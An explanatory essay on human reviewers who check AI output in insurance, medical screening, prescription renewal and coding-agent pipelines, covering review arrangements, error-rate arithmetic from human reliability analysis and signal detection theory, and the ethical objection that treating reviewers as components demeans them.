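# Human reviewers in AI pipelines: workload, error and responsibility

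## What human reviewers do in an AI pipeline

An AI pipeline is a sequence of steps, some done by AI and some by people, that turns inputs into decisions, documents or actions. A reviewer is a person who checks what the AI system has produced or proposes to do, and can approve, change or reject it. Many reviewers used to do the work they now check. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians as moving from decision-maker to AI reviewer. For example, a doctor who once wrote each message to a patient now accepts, rejects or revises a draft.

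Lawyers and engineers often call this person a "human in the loop", which is a broader term. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article, apply it to anyone involved in a particular decision that an algorithm helps to make. This includes a pilot who shares a flight with an autopilot and a clerk who checks a form. Their definition deliberately doesn't require the person to be effective, because they found that the law regularly puts people into automated processes without ensuring that they can do what is required of them. They also warn that the person at the point of decision is only the most visible one involved. Engineers chose the training data, and managers decided to buy the system and how to use it.

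### Three examples

Since July 2025, the insurer Allianz has used an AI system called Project Nemo in Australia to prepare claims under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes the system's seven AI agents, programs that each carry out one task largely on their own. One agent checks that the policy covers spoiled food, another confirms that there was a storm, and others look for fraud and work out the payment. An audit agent then summarizes the results for a claims professional, who starts from that summary and makes the payment decision. All this takes less than five minutes from the moment the customer files.

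In breast screening the reviewer is a radiologist, and standard practice in Sweden is for two radiologists to read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 105,934 women that compared this practice with one in which AI sorted the images first and helped radiologists spot suspicious findings. The AI gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Specificity was the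 same in both groups, with 98.5% of women without cancer correctly given the all-clear.

Coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf, can ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's agent originally asked the user by default to approve every file it wrote and every command it ran. On 14 August 2026, an automated check took over most of these approvals in new sessions on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the person. People also still review the results, including engineers at Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, who review finished pull requests, which are packaged sets of changes to a codebase.

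### Catches, misses and false alarms

A miss is a wrong item that the reviewer approves. A false alarm is a correct item that the reviewer rejects or flags as wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong items shown to a reviewer that the reviewer stops or corrects. The base rate is the share of all items that are wrong before review. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 draft letters, of which 5 are wrong. If the reviewer stops 4 of those 5 and also sends back 3 correct letters, the base rate is 5% and the catch rate is 80%, with one miss and three false alarms.

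Reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. Crootof and colleagues note that a classifier tuned to find more cancerous lesions will typically also label more harmless ones as cancer, and a person told to be stricter presumably faces the same tradeoff. It also matters whose performance a figure measures. The 80.5% in the Swedish trial is based on the cancers that radiologists and AI found together, so it doesn't measure the radiologists' own catch rate or how often they corrected the AI's mistakes.

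### Four positions for a reviewer

Reviewers see items at different points in a pipeline, and one pilot in Utah uses four review arrangements. In January 2026 the state began letting Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) describes the pilot's terms.

For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Rejecting a renewal at this point completely prevents the harm it would have caused, but every patient has to wait for a physician. Permission prompts in Claude Code also let a person approve or reject an action before it happens.

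For the next 1,000 patients, physicians check every decision after the system has made it, so they are reviewing a finished output. In Utah the patient may already have the pills by then, and the physician would have to correct any error afterwards. Some other finished outputs can be reviewed before they take effect. For example, an engineer can read a whole pull request before any of it goes live.

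Throughout the pilot, the system refers a case to a physician when it is uncertain whether to renew. Having people decide only the cases the AI refers to them saves the most labour, and insurers do this too. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the company's German pet insurance business processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025 and sent cases to human experts when the system was uncertain. In the Australian food claims, possible rejections go to experienced handlers. However, reviewers who see only the doubtful cases never see those in which the AI is confident and wrong.

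In the last phase, the pilot calls for a monthly review of 5 to 10% of the renewals. The review gives an estimate of how often the AI goes wrong, though it doesn't help patients whose renewals fall outside the sample. Anyone using the other three arrangements needs that estimate to judge how much checking is enough. Allianz similarly uses dashboards to compare AI outputs with the actual outcomes of claims.

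One physician can hold several roles at once. TechTarget reported that the Utah system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, which then went to a physician for review, and escalated the other 28%. Physicians therefore saw every case, either to review a recommendation or to take over an escalated case. The arrangement can also change while the safeguard keeps the same name. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in a medical journal, counts the review of the first 250 patients among the pilot's meaningful safeguards. When the state's medical board urged an immediate suspension, the Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the pilot was still in Phase One, with a licensed physician reviewing every refill. That reassurance applies only to the first 250 patients.

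People also seem to behave differently at different points in a pipeline. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic suspects that many users have stopped reading the prompts, but the gap alone doesn't prove this, because most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands.

### What a reviewer can change

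A reviewer's influence depends on more than timing. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems by that influence, using the oracle machine from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question, and continue with the answer. In the paper, the outside source is the person. The paper counts a question as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. Pressing an emergency stop doesn't qualify, since it ends the computation with no output.

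In trivial monitoring, the system makes no real queries to the reviewer. The input alone determines the output (the machine computes a total function), and the reviewer can let the machine proceed or halt it but can't change the output. In an endpoint action, the system makes exactly one real query, at the end, and the reviewer's answer is the output. The reviewer can choose or rewrite the result but can't affect how the machine got there. Theorists call this a many-one reduction. Involved interaction has more than one real query, possibly with no upper limit, and corresponds to a Turing reduction. The machine and reviewer take turns, so the reviewer can change the intermediate steps and what the machine takes into account.

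Chiodo and colleagues illustrate this with a route planner. A driver who can only accept or refuse one proposed route is monitoring. A driver who chooses among several routes is taking an endpoint action, and one who works out with the machine when to leave, where to stop and what to optimise is engaged in involved interaction. The difference between the last two depends partly on how many options a person can handle. Twenty yes-or-no questions could in principle be replaced by a single choice at the end, but the driver would have to choose from 2<sup>20</sup> routes, a little over a million.

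The same job title can cover any of these. A claims handler who can only release or hold a payment is monitoring, while one who can also change the amount acts at the endpoint. Chiodo and colleagues call monitoring "trivial" in a mathematical sense, and accept that a stop button can be crucial to safety. But they expect monitoring to suffer most from fatigue, too much trust in the machine and people who lack the courage to halt it. An endpoint action depends entirely on one moment, so a confusing screen or too little time can ruin it.

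Some researchers favour involved interaction where possible, because it gives the person the most power to intervene and breaks one large black box into several smaller ones. Their argument is theoretical, and they concede that long exchanges tire people and can hide shallow engagement behind many clicks. Long exchanges also take time. A pipeline meant to settle small claims in minutes can't stop to consult someone at every step, which is why so much review happens at the end.

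### Why organisations want a person there

Organisations require a reviewer for legal and reputational reasons, write Tate and Yang, in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*. The law treats an AI tool as property, which can't owe duties to anyone, so some person or organisation has to answer for its output. Employers then expect the reviewer to approve outputs, settle ambiguous cases, give feedback that improves the tool and supply ethical judgement. Crootof and colleagues separate the possible purposes into nine roles, and say that the list is not exhaustive:

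- corrective: the person fixes factual errors, biased results, and answers that suit most cases but not this one, such as a surgical risk score that assumes blood transfusions for a patient who refuses them
- resilience: the person takes over or shuts the system down when it breaks
- justificatory: the person gives reasons, which someone facing a prison sentence or a dismissal may need in order to accept the decision or contest it
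- dignitary: a human decision-maker shows respect for the person whose case it is, on the view that leaving a weighty decision to an algorithm treats that person as an object
- accountability: somebody is there to bear legal or moral responsibility
- stand-in: the person's presence demonstrates that someone has done something about the risks of automation, whether or not it helps
- friction: the person slows the system down, as a rule requiring human approval of each trade would slow high-frequency trading
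- "warm body": the person keeps a job
- interface: the person links the system to its users, like a tax adviser who enters a client's answers into specialised software

Correcting errors is one of the nine roles, and a reviewer in that role must be able to change the result. A reviewer who justifies decisions needs insight into how the machine reached them but doesn't need the power to alter them. A reviewer who is there to absorb liability may need no power at all. Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes a person who takes the blame in this way for a system they barely controlled.

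Corrective review can be valuable. Michigan's unemployment agency once ran a system, MIDAS, that accused people of benefit fraud with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit that found 93% of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the accusation. Even the reviewed cases had a very high error rate, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't reliably measure the reviewers' effect.

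In practice, the roles overlap. Allianz says of Project Nemo that ultimate responsibility always rests with a claims professional, which is the accountability role, but it also mentions fairness and empathy. In medicine, some writers think the corrective role now disguises other roles. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argue that human oversight of healthcare AI works more as symbolic reassurance than as protection, which makes the clinician a stand-in. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, object that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors. A catch rate can show whether a reviewer is succeeding in the corrective role, but it doesn't measure whether a patient feels respected or whether the right person answers for a mistake.

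### An invented insurer

AI has made output quick to produce, but checking has not kept up. Tate and Yang estimate that the creator of a report used to put in about 80% of the effort and the reviewer 20%, and that generative AI has reversed the shares. Their estimate is an impression drawn from a panel discussion with people in industry, not a measurement.

An imaginary insurer uses AI to draft 1,000 claim decisions a day. Of these, 2%, or 20, are wrong, and nobody knows in advance which. Four reviewers can approve, rewrite or reject any draft before it reaches the customer, and each has six hours a day for review. A careful check takes three minutes, so checking every draft would take 50 hours. The reviewers have 24 hours between them, which is enough for 480 careful checks.

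The four reviewers have time to check only 480 of the 1,000 decisions properly, but company rules require a reviewer's signature on all of them. On the other 520, the signature mainly provides a name. If one of those decisions is wrong and goes out signed, it counts as a miss, just as if someone had studied it and overlooked the problem. Describing the reviewers as parts of a system, with a capacity and an error rate, makes the lack of time visible, but it may demean them. If they are assumed never to fail, the problem stays hidden and they may be blamed for decisions they had no time to read.

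## Describing a reviewer as a component with an error rate

The idea of describing a reviewer as a component is much older than AI. It means giving figures for how often the person fails, in which direction, and which conditions make failure more likely, as an engineer would for a valve or a sensor. The imaginary insurer could use these figures to estimate how many wrong decisions will reach its customers.

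### From cockpits to control rooms

Psychologists began to describe people this way in military aviation, during and just after the Second World War. In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones analysed 460 errors pilots had made in operating aircraft controls. Many of the pilots had confused one control with another, a mistake that better cockpit design makes less likely. In a chapter that the US Air Force issued as a technical report, Fitts organised the design of controls around the concept of "man as a link in a control system". He also recommended studying whole systems to find the critical human links and the sources of error.

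In 1951 Fitts edited a report on how to divide air traffic control between people and machines. Its 11 comparisons became known as Fitts's list:

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| detecting faint light or sound | responding quickly and applying force smoothly |
| perceiving patterns of light or sound | repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising and using flexible procedures | storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
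| storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | deductive reasoning, including computation |
| inductive reasoning | doing many different things at once |
| exercising judgement | |

Fitts and his co-authors warned that they could not foresee what future machines would do, and machine learning has since made parts of the left-hand column out of date. Their views on checking have held up better. They wrote that people with little to do become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. Someone who has to take over in an emergency also needs to know already what has been going on. They concluded that, as a rule, machines should monitor people, whereas an insurer whose staff check AI drafts has people monitoring a machine.

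Human reliability analysts estimate how likely a person is to get each step of a task wrong, and combine these estimates with the failure rates of pumps, valves and other equipment. Swain and Guttmann's (1980) *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* sets out the best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). It includes a section titled "The Human as a System Component" and a table of estimates of how often a checker fails to detect another person's errors.

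A training course from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains how THERP works. The analyst divides a task into small steps and looks up a nominal error probability for each. These figures come from reactor control rooms, bomb-building plants and chemical plants, and partly from experts' estimates. The analyst then multiplies each figure by 1, 2, 4, 5 or 10 to allow for stress, the type of task and the person's experience. If failure at one step makes failure at the next more likely, the analyst also adjusts the later figure. The probability that the whole task fails is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure. Finally, the analyst varies the inputs to see how much the result changes.

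SPAR-H, a simpler method that the NRC derived from THERP, starts with an error probability of 0.001 for an action and 0.01 for a diagnosis. In one of the course's examples, operators have to restore a plant's service water. They have only just enough time, which multiplies the probability of failure by 10. High stress multiplies it by 2, and high complexity by 5:

0.001 × 10 × 2 × 5 = 0.1

The failure rate has risen from one in a thousand attempts to one in ten. Training also affects the estimate. Little experience multiplies the probability of failure by 3 for an action and by 10 for a diagnosis, while extensive experience halves either. If there isn't enough time to do the task, the analyst sets the probability of failure at 1. By that rule, the probability is 1 for each of the 520 decisions a day that the insurer's reviewers have no time to check.

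Multiplying can produce impossible answers. Take a diagnosis with barely enough time, little training and a poor display, each of which multiplies the figure by 10. The result is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10, and no probability can exceed 1. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, analysts therefore use a corrected formula, in which p is the nominal probability and M is the product of the multipliers:

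corrected probability = pM / (p(M − 1) + 1)

This brings the diagnosis figure down to 0.91. It barely changes the service-water figure, which falls from 0.1 to 0.091.

The handbook's error probabilities are less exact than they look. Bell and Swain (1983) explain in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* that most of them are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and that their uncertainty ranges rest on judgement. Most concern actions that follow rules, and there was relatively little information on errors of interpretation or decision-making. Checking an AI's reasoning about an insurance claim is largely interpretation, so it would be a mistake to take a reviewer's error rate from a table for reactor operators.

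The principle that an error rate belongs to a person doing a particular task under particular conditions does carry over to reviewers. Besides supporting calculation, the final edition, *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, is meant to help its users recognise equipment, policies and written procedures that make errors likely. A high error rate is a reason to check the time allowed, the screen and the instructions before looking for a more careful reviewer.

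### How many errors pass

Suppose the insurer hires enough reviewers to check all 1,000 drafts properly. They catch 70% of the wrong drafts and flag 5% of the correct ones. Both rates are invented, though researchers have measured real rates for several kinds of AI output.

Of the 20 wrong drafts, the reviewers catch 14 and miss 6. They also flag 49 of the 980 sound drafts, so only 14 of their 63 flags, or 22%, are right. They approve the other 937 drafts, including the 6 wrong ones they missed, so 0.64% of approved drafts are wrong, compared with 2% of all the AI's drafts. In exchange for this lower error rate, someone has to recheck 49 sound drafts.

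The same calculation works for any pipeline. If N is the number of items, b the base rate, c the catch rate and f the share of sound items that the reviewer flags (the false-alarm rate), then:

errors that pass = N × b × (1 − c)

share of flags that are right = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a better AI model reduces the wrong drafts from 20 to 5, while the reviewers stay as good as before. On average they now catch 3.5 errors and miss 1.5, so customers are better off. But the reviewers still flag about 50 sound drafts, so by the second formula only 6.6% of their flags are right. A manager who judged them by that figure would conclude that they had become much worse.

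### Sensitivity and willingness to flag

The manager may respond to these false alarms by telling reviewers to flag less. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for problems such as spotting radar signals, can predict the effect of this instruction.

According to the theory, each item arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong items arouse more suspicion on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap, because a sound decision on an unusual claim can look odd and a wrong decision can look ordinary. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a normal, bell-shaped curve with the same spread in each group. The reviewer flags every item that arouses more than a certain amount of suspicion.

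The reviewer's results then depend on two things. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. It describes how well the reviewer can tell wrong items from sound ones. The threshold describes how much suspicion it takes before the reviewer flags something. Sensitivity can be calculated from the catch rate and the false-alarm rate:

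d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into the value below which that percentage of the standard normal distribution lies. For example, z(50%) is 0, the centre of the distribution. For the insurer's reviewers, z(70%) is 0.524 and z(5%) is −1.645, so d′ is 0.524 − (−1.645), or about 2.17.

Now the reviewers do as the manager asks and cut false alarms from 5% to 1%. They are as good as before at telling wrong from sound, so d′ is still 2.17. Since z(1%) is −2.326, z(catch rate) must be 2.169 − 2.326, or −0.157, which corresponds to a catch rate of about 44%. Reviewers with the same sensitivity could also aim to catch 90% of errors, but they would then flag 19% of the sound drafts:

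| False-alarm rate | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | Sound drafts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44% | 8.8 | 11.2 | 10 | 47% |
| 5% | 70% | 14 | 6 | 49 | 22% |
| 19% | 90% | 18 | 2 | 184 | 9% |

The manager's instruction prevents 39 false alarms a day but lets about five more wrong decisions through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Flagging an item makes sense if the chance that it is wrong, times the harm of a miss, is greater than the chance that it is sound, times the harm of a false alarm. With the insurer's base rate and a d′ of 2.17, a false-alarm rate of 5% is best if a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm, and a rate of 1% is best if a miss is only about three times as bad. A manager who tells reviewers to flag less is therefore judging, knowingly or not, how bad it is to refuse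 a valid claim.

A low catch rate can also have different causes. Reviewers who catch 44% of errors with 1% false alarms have a d′ of 2.17 and are reluctant to flag. If they catch 44% with 5% false alarms, their d′ is only 1.49, which means they have more trouble telling errors from correct work, perhaps because they are tired or the file lacks information they need. Encouraging the reluctant reviewers to flag more would help, but the same encouragement would mostly produce more false alarms from the others. An organisation that counts only missed errors can't tell which problem it has.

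Reviewers with greater sensitivity can catch more wrong drafts without flagging more sound ones. With a d′ of 3, reviewers who flag 5% of sound drafts would catch 91% of the wrong ones.

### Speed and suggestion in reading medical images

Time pressure could lower a reviewer's sensitivity, shift the threshold, or both. In *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts*, Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018) tested this with 37 undergraduates and 19 pathologists. Participants saw images of single white blood cells and judged whether each was a blast cell, a sign of acute leukaemia. In some rounds they had five seconds for each image, and in others one second. In a third kind of round, a red dot appeared before half of the images to indicate that the next cell was probably a blast. Participants knew that the dot was right only 65% of the time.

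Experience made a large difference to sensitivity, and average d′ was lower in every group under time pressure:

| Group | d′ with five seconds | d′ with one second |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 1.45 | 1.22 |
| Pathologists with fewer than four training rotations in blood pathology | 2.22 | 1.86 |
| Pathologists with four or more rotations | 2.73 | 2.50 |

Only the undergraduates' decline was statistically significant, but there were just nine or ten pathologists in each group, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. If the pathologists' drop from 2.22 to 1.86 is real, it would reduce their catch rate from 72% to 59% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Time pressure didn't reliably shift the threshold in any group.

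Signal detection theory doesn't account for response times, so Trueblood and colleagues also used the diffusion decision model, in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough for one answer or the other. Because this model uses response times as well as choices, it can separate how quickly someone gathers evidence from how much they require. The pathologists were better at the task than the students, but by this analysis both groups settled for less evidence when they had to hurry. The red dot also gave both groups a slight bias towards "blast" before they had seen the cell.

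An AI's draft may create a similar expectation, and so may the way a case reaches the reviewer. Trueblood and colleagues note that clearly normal images rarely reach a senior pathologist, who therefore has reason to suspect a problem in any image that does. A claims handler who receives only the cases an AI has escalated is in much the same position.

The experiment's conditions differ from those in an insurance office. Half of the cells were blasts, whereas only 2% of the insurer's drafts are wrong, and reviewers spend more than one second on a claim. A study of working laboratory staff, which Trueblood and colleagues cite, is closer to ordinary review. When staff spent 3.7 minutes on each slide instead of 5, their false-negative rate rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, even though they were using an automated imaging system.

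### Two reviewers in a row

A second reviewer may catch some of the 6 errors that the first one misses, depending on how much their misses overlap. If the second reviewer also misses 30% of errors, and the two people's misses are independent, then an average of 6 × 0.3, or 1.8, errors get past both of them, and together they catch 91%. If the second reviewer misses the same 6 errors as the first, the company pays for a second review without catching any more errors.

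Misses can overlap completely even when the reviewers never speak to each other. Suppose 14 of the 20 errors are obvious from the file, while the other 6 depend on a document that nobody attached. Any careful reviewer will catch 14 and miss 6, a catch rate of 70%, and a hundred such reviewers in a row would still catch only those 14. Reviewers can also miss the same errors because they use the same confusing screen, had the same training or read the same persuasive explanation from the AI. A second reviewer who sees a colleague's signature may also check less carefully.

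Swain and Guttmann's handbook has five levels of dependence between tasks, from zero to complete. At the level they call high, the probability of a second failure is halfway between its usual value and 1. For the insurer's second reviewer that is (0.3 + 1) / 2, or 0.65, so 3.9 errors pass. In an example from the NRC course, operators have a 0.01 probability of failing to close one valve and, if they fail, a 0.5 probability of failing to close another, so the chance of both failures is 0.005. If the failures were independent and each had a probability of 0.01, the chance of both would be 0.0001, which is 50 times smaller.

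A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If either reviewer can stop a draft and their false alarms are independent, the second flags about 47 of the 931 sound drafts the first approved, which raises the total number of false alarms to about 96. Even if their misses are also independent, only 16% of all flags are correct. The most useful second reviewer is one who has different information from the first, such as the original documents instead of the AI's summary.

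### What an error rate leaves out

All these calculations assume that someone knows which items are wrong. Trueblood and colleagues asked three expert pathologists to classify 840 images and kept only the 633 on which the experts agreed. That was sensible for an experiment, but an insurer can't leave out a quarter of its claims just because experienced handlers disagree about them. When there is no agreed right answer, a catch rate measures how often the reviewer agrees with whoever decided which items were wrong.

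Reviewers also notice problems that nobody asked them to look for. A handler checking payment amounts may realise that a dozen claims contain the same photograph, or that customers keep misunderstanding one sentence in the policy. Neither discovery counts as a catch if the insurer's list of errors covers only wrong amounts and wrong refusals. A reviewer may also question the task itself, for example by arguing that the AI shouldn't refuse claims from recently bereaved customers at all. If the drafts are correct under the company's rules, the reviewer's objections would count as false alarms.

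The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan made a more general objection in 1963. To compare a person with a machine, a designer has to describe the person's work in terms that also fit a machine. But an engineer can in principle build a machine to do any work described that precisely, and the machine would probably do it better. The comparison will therefore always tend to favour replacing the person. Jordan accepted the facts in Fitts's list but thought designers shouldn't use them to compare people with machines. He thought they should treat the two as complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible. Fitts had by then reached a similar view, and in 1962 described his attempt at a list as "trivial and somewhat misleading".

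Jordan's objection is about design, and is separate from the ethical complaint that such comparisons demean people. It has lost some force because current AI systems can handle many tasks that nobody has specified precisely, and can also be inconsistent. The insurer also needs to know how many wrong refusals will reach customers this week, and it can't learn that from complementarity. But Jordan was right that if a job consists only of what a catch rate measures, a machine should do it. If the insurer wants its reviewers to spot strange patterns and question its rules, it has to give them time for that and someone to report to, and judge that work by something other than their catch rate.

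People often shorten the two columns of Fitts's list to "MABA-MABA", for "men are better at, machines are better at". Crootof and colleagues describe a "MABA-MABA trap", which policymakers fall into when they worry about an algorithm's weaknesses and add a person to the process, hoping that the person's strengths will make up for those weaknesses. Crootof and colleagues object that a human-machine system is more than the sum of its parts and has problems of its own, so they want lawmakers to regulate the whole system.

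The insurer's calculation can also be wrong if its figures come from a different setting. A claims handler who finds 70% of errors in colleagues' work may find fewer in fluent AI drafts, where the mistakes are different and the text suggests an answer. The AI's error rate could change too, if its developers rely on reviewers to catch its mistakes. To find out how many errors will get through, the insurer has to test its reviewers on this AI's drafts, with the screens and time they will have on the job.

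## The objection that this reduces people to parts

If the insurer tests its reviewers, it will end up with a table of miss rates that looks much like an engineer's table of pump failures. Some people find that demeaning. Their objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A component matters only for what it contributes to a system, and its owner may replace it with anything that contributes more.
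2. Nobody may treat a person only in that way.
3. An organisation that describes its reviewers as components with error rates treats them only in that way.
4. So the organisation wrongs its reviewers.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false.

### Parts and persons

Pumps matter only for what they contribute, and their owner owes them no rest, warning or explanation. Immanuel Kant distinguished things with a price, which can be replaced by an equivalent, from people, who have a dignity that has no equivalent. The insurer can still give a retiring reviewer's post to someone else without denying anyone's dignity. It would deny reviewers' dignity if it held that nothing about them counts except the errors they catch.

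The ban on treating people that way comes from Kant's formula of humanity, which requires us to treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* points out, waiters use customers to earn tips and customers use waiters to get food, usually without wronging each other. Philosophers disagree about when using someone becomes merely using them, but several of their tests are easy to apply to the insurer.

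Onora O'Neill's test is whether people could prevent the use by refusing it. Deception and coercion both take away that chance. Suppose the insurer tells its reviewers that every signature protects a customer, but they have no time to check 520 of the decisions they sign each day, and for those it mainly wants a name on the file. The reviewers can't refuse that use, because the insurer has hidden it from them.

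Another test is whether people could share the purpose they are used for. Reviewers can easily share the aim of stopping wrong refusals, but they could hardly share the aim of shifting blame from the company to someone else, because it conflicts with too much else they want, such as keeping their jobs.

The reviewers agreed to do the work, and on some accounts informed, voluntary consent is enough to show that they aren't merely being used. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample in which a mother who can't afford good schools agrees to become a rich person's slave if the rich person pays for her children's education. She understands the arrangement and nobody has threatened her, yet some philosophers think the rich person is merely using her. If they are right, an employment contract doesn't settle whether an employer treats its reviewers properly.

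Derek Parfit took "merely" more literally. On his rough definition, we treat people merely as means if we use them, ignore their well-being and moral claims, and would do to them whatever best served our aims. He imagined a gangster who sees a barista this way but pays for coffee like any other customer. The gangster's attitude is ugly, but buying the coffee doesn't seem wrong. A manager could likewise think of reviewers as parts and still give them enough time, fair pay and a hearing. Kant would condemn any contempt the manager expressed, but on Parfit's account the second premise is too strong as a rule about actions. A safer premise is that organisations may not act on such an attitude when doing so harms or deceives people.

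The third premise is the weakest, because recording one fact about people doesn't deny other facts about them. An optician who tests a driver's eyes is measuring an imperfect instrument, and few drivers take offence. Whether an organisation treats reviewers only as components depends on what it does with their error rates and what else about them it takes into account.

### The reverse centaur

Some employers do treat people roughly as the third premise describes. The writer Cory Doctorow calls the result a "reverse centaur". A centaur is a person helped by a machine, such as a chess grandmaster with a computer, and in a reverse centaur the person helps the machine. Doctorow's examples in Pluralistic's *Reverse centaurs and the failure of AI*, from 2021, include Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for low-paid mental piecework that software can't do. He also cites the journalist Sarah O'Connor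 on warehouses, where workers pick about 100 items an hour when they walk around and more than 300 in an automated system where robots set the pace.

Doctorow has since written a book on the idea, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Enshittification Comes for AI* quotes the book's definition, in which the person has been "conscripted" into assisting the machine. Unlike the earlier description, this implies that the person had no choice, which brings the definition closer to O'Neill's test.

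In the 2021 essay, Doctorow appeals to Kant's formula but leaves out "merely". Without that word, the formula would imply that customers wrong every waiter who serves them. His own diagnosis is more precise: "The problem here isn't automation, it's power." He means that the robots could have made warehouse work easier, but the owners used them to get more out of each worker.

The insurer's reviewers fit the description of a reverse centaur if they try to look at every draft, because the AI's output then sets their pace. With 24 hours for 1,000 drafts, they have 86 seconds for each, less than half of the three minutes a careful check takes. If the company paid for the full 50 hours, or slowed the AI to match the reviewers, the same people would do the same task at a speed that suited them. Error rates are used in both the faster and slower arrangements, so they can't be what makes someone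 a reverse centaur. They could even help show how much damage the faster pace does.

People who call review work dehumanising may mean different things. Reviewers may lose their standing because nobody listens to what they know. They may lose discretion and skill, or they may have to sign judgements whose terms someone else has set. Each of these problems can occur without the others, and each needs a different remedy.

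### When nobody hears an objection

*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes the loss of standing among data annotators, content moderators and junior operators. When these workers flag errors, companies treat their assessments as training signals rather than professional judgements. The workers' corrections keep "autonomous" systems reliable, but the systems get the credit. The paper connects this with epistemic injustice, Miranda Fricker's term for the wrong of denying people credibility as knowers because of their social position.

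A related wrong is epistemic objectification. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) defines it as treating a knower as a mere source or object of information, without a perspective, reasons or standing of their own. If the insurer's managers listen to senior handlers but dismiss the same point from a junior one, they commit the injustice Fricker described. Software that gives no handler a place to say what is wrong with a draft objectifies all of them equally. For example, a reviewer may reject a draft because the AI has applied the wrong definition of "storm" to the policy. The system records only the rejection, and the next day the reviewer finds the same error in ten more drafts.

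Using a reviewer's objections as training data is not wrong in itself, and some reviewers want it. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, spent three months with eight tutors on a university statistics course. The tutors reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and commented on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect the assistant, so at first the comments didn't change it. In a workshop after six weeks, the tutors' biggest concern was that they couldn't tell whether their work had any effect.

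In week nine the researchers used the comments to revise the assistant's instructions. They also gave the tutors several new tools, including an inbox with feedback on their comments. Seven tutors then reported a greater sense of mastery, and the eighth reported no change. All eight still had doubts about their impact. With so few people and so many changes at once, the study can't show which change helped, but it suggests that reviewers want to see what happens to their objections.

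Ignoring objections can also distort the error rate. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation, the labelling of examples from which AI systems learn. It found that the field commonly treats annotators as interchangeable "data processing units" and as noisy sensors, and removes their disagreements by majority vote or other statistics. In one study it cites, changing a panel's members changed 14% of its verdicts on whether comments were toxic.

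According to *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), several people label each item but only one label is kept, and companies monitor workers' consistency and retrain them. In such a system, an annotator who notices something the others missed will look inaccurate. But this criticism applies mainly to questions on which reasonable people disagree. If a customer is owed 430 dollars and the AI's draft offers 340, the draft is wrong no matter who reviews it.

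### Discretion and skill

Reviewers with discretion can choose what to examine and how to respond to it. Munir and colleagues describe annotation systems that force complex judgements into simple categories, because uniform answers are faster to produce and easier to reproduce. They call this deskilling, since annotators can no longer use their knowledge of context.

People may also lose skills through lack of practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI weakens the mental abilities on which reliable oversight depends. Their position paper doesn't report an experiment of its own. If they are right, the insurer's catch rate may fall as its reviewers get out of the habit of assessing claims from scratch. An engineer could allow for that decline as they would for wear in a machine part, but the catch rate measures only the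 company's loss. The reviewers may also lose the ability to do the work that once made them employable elsewhere.

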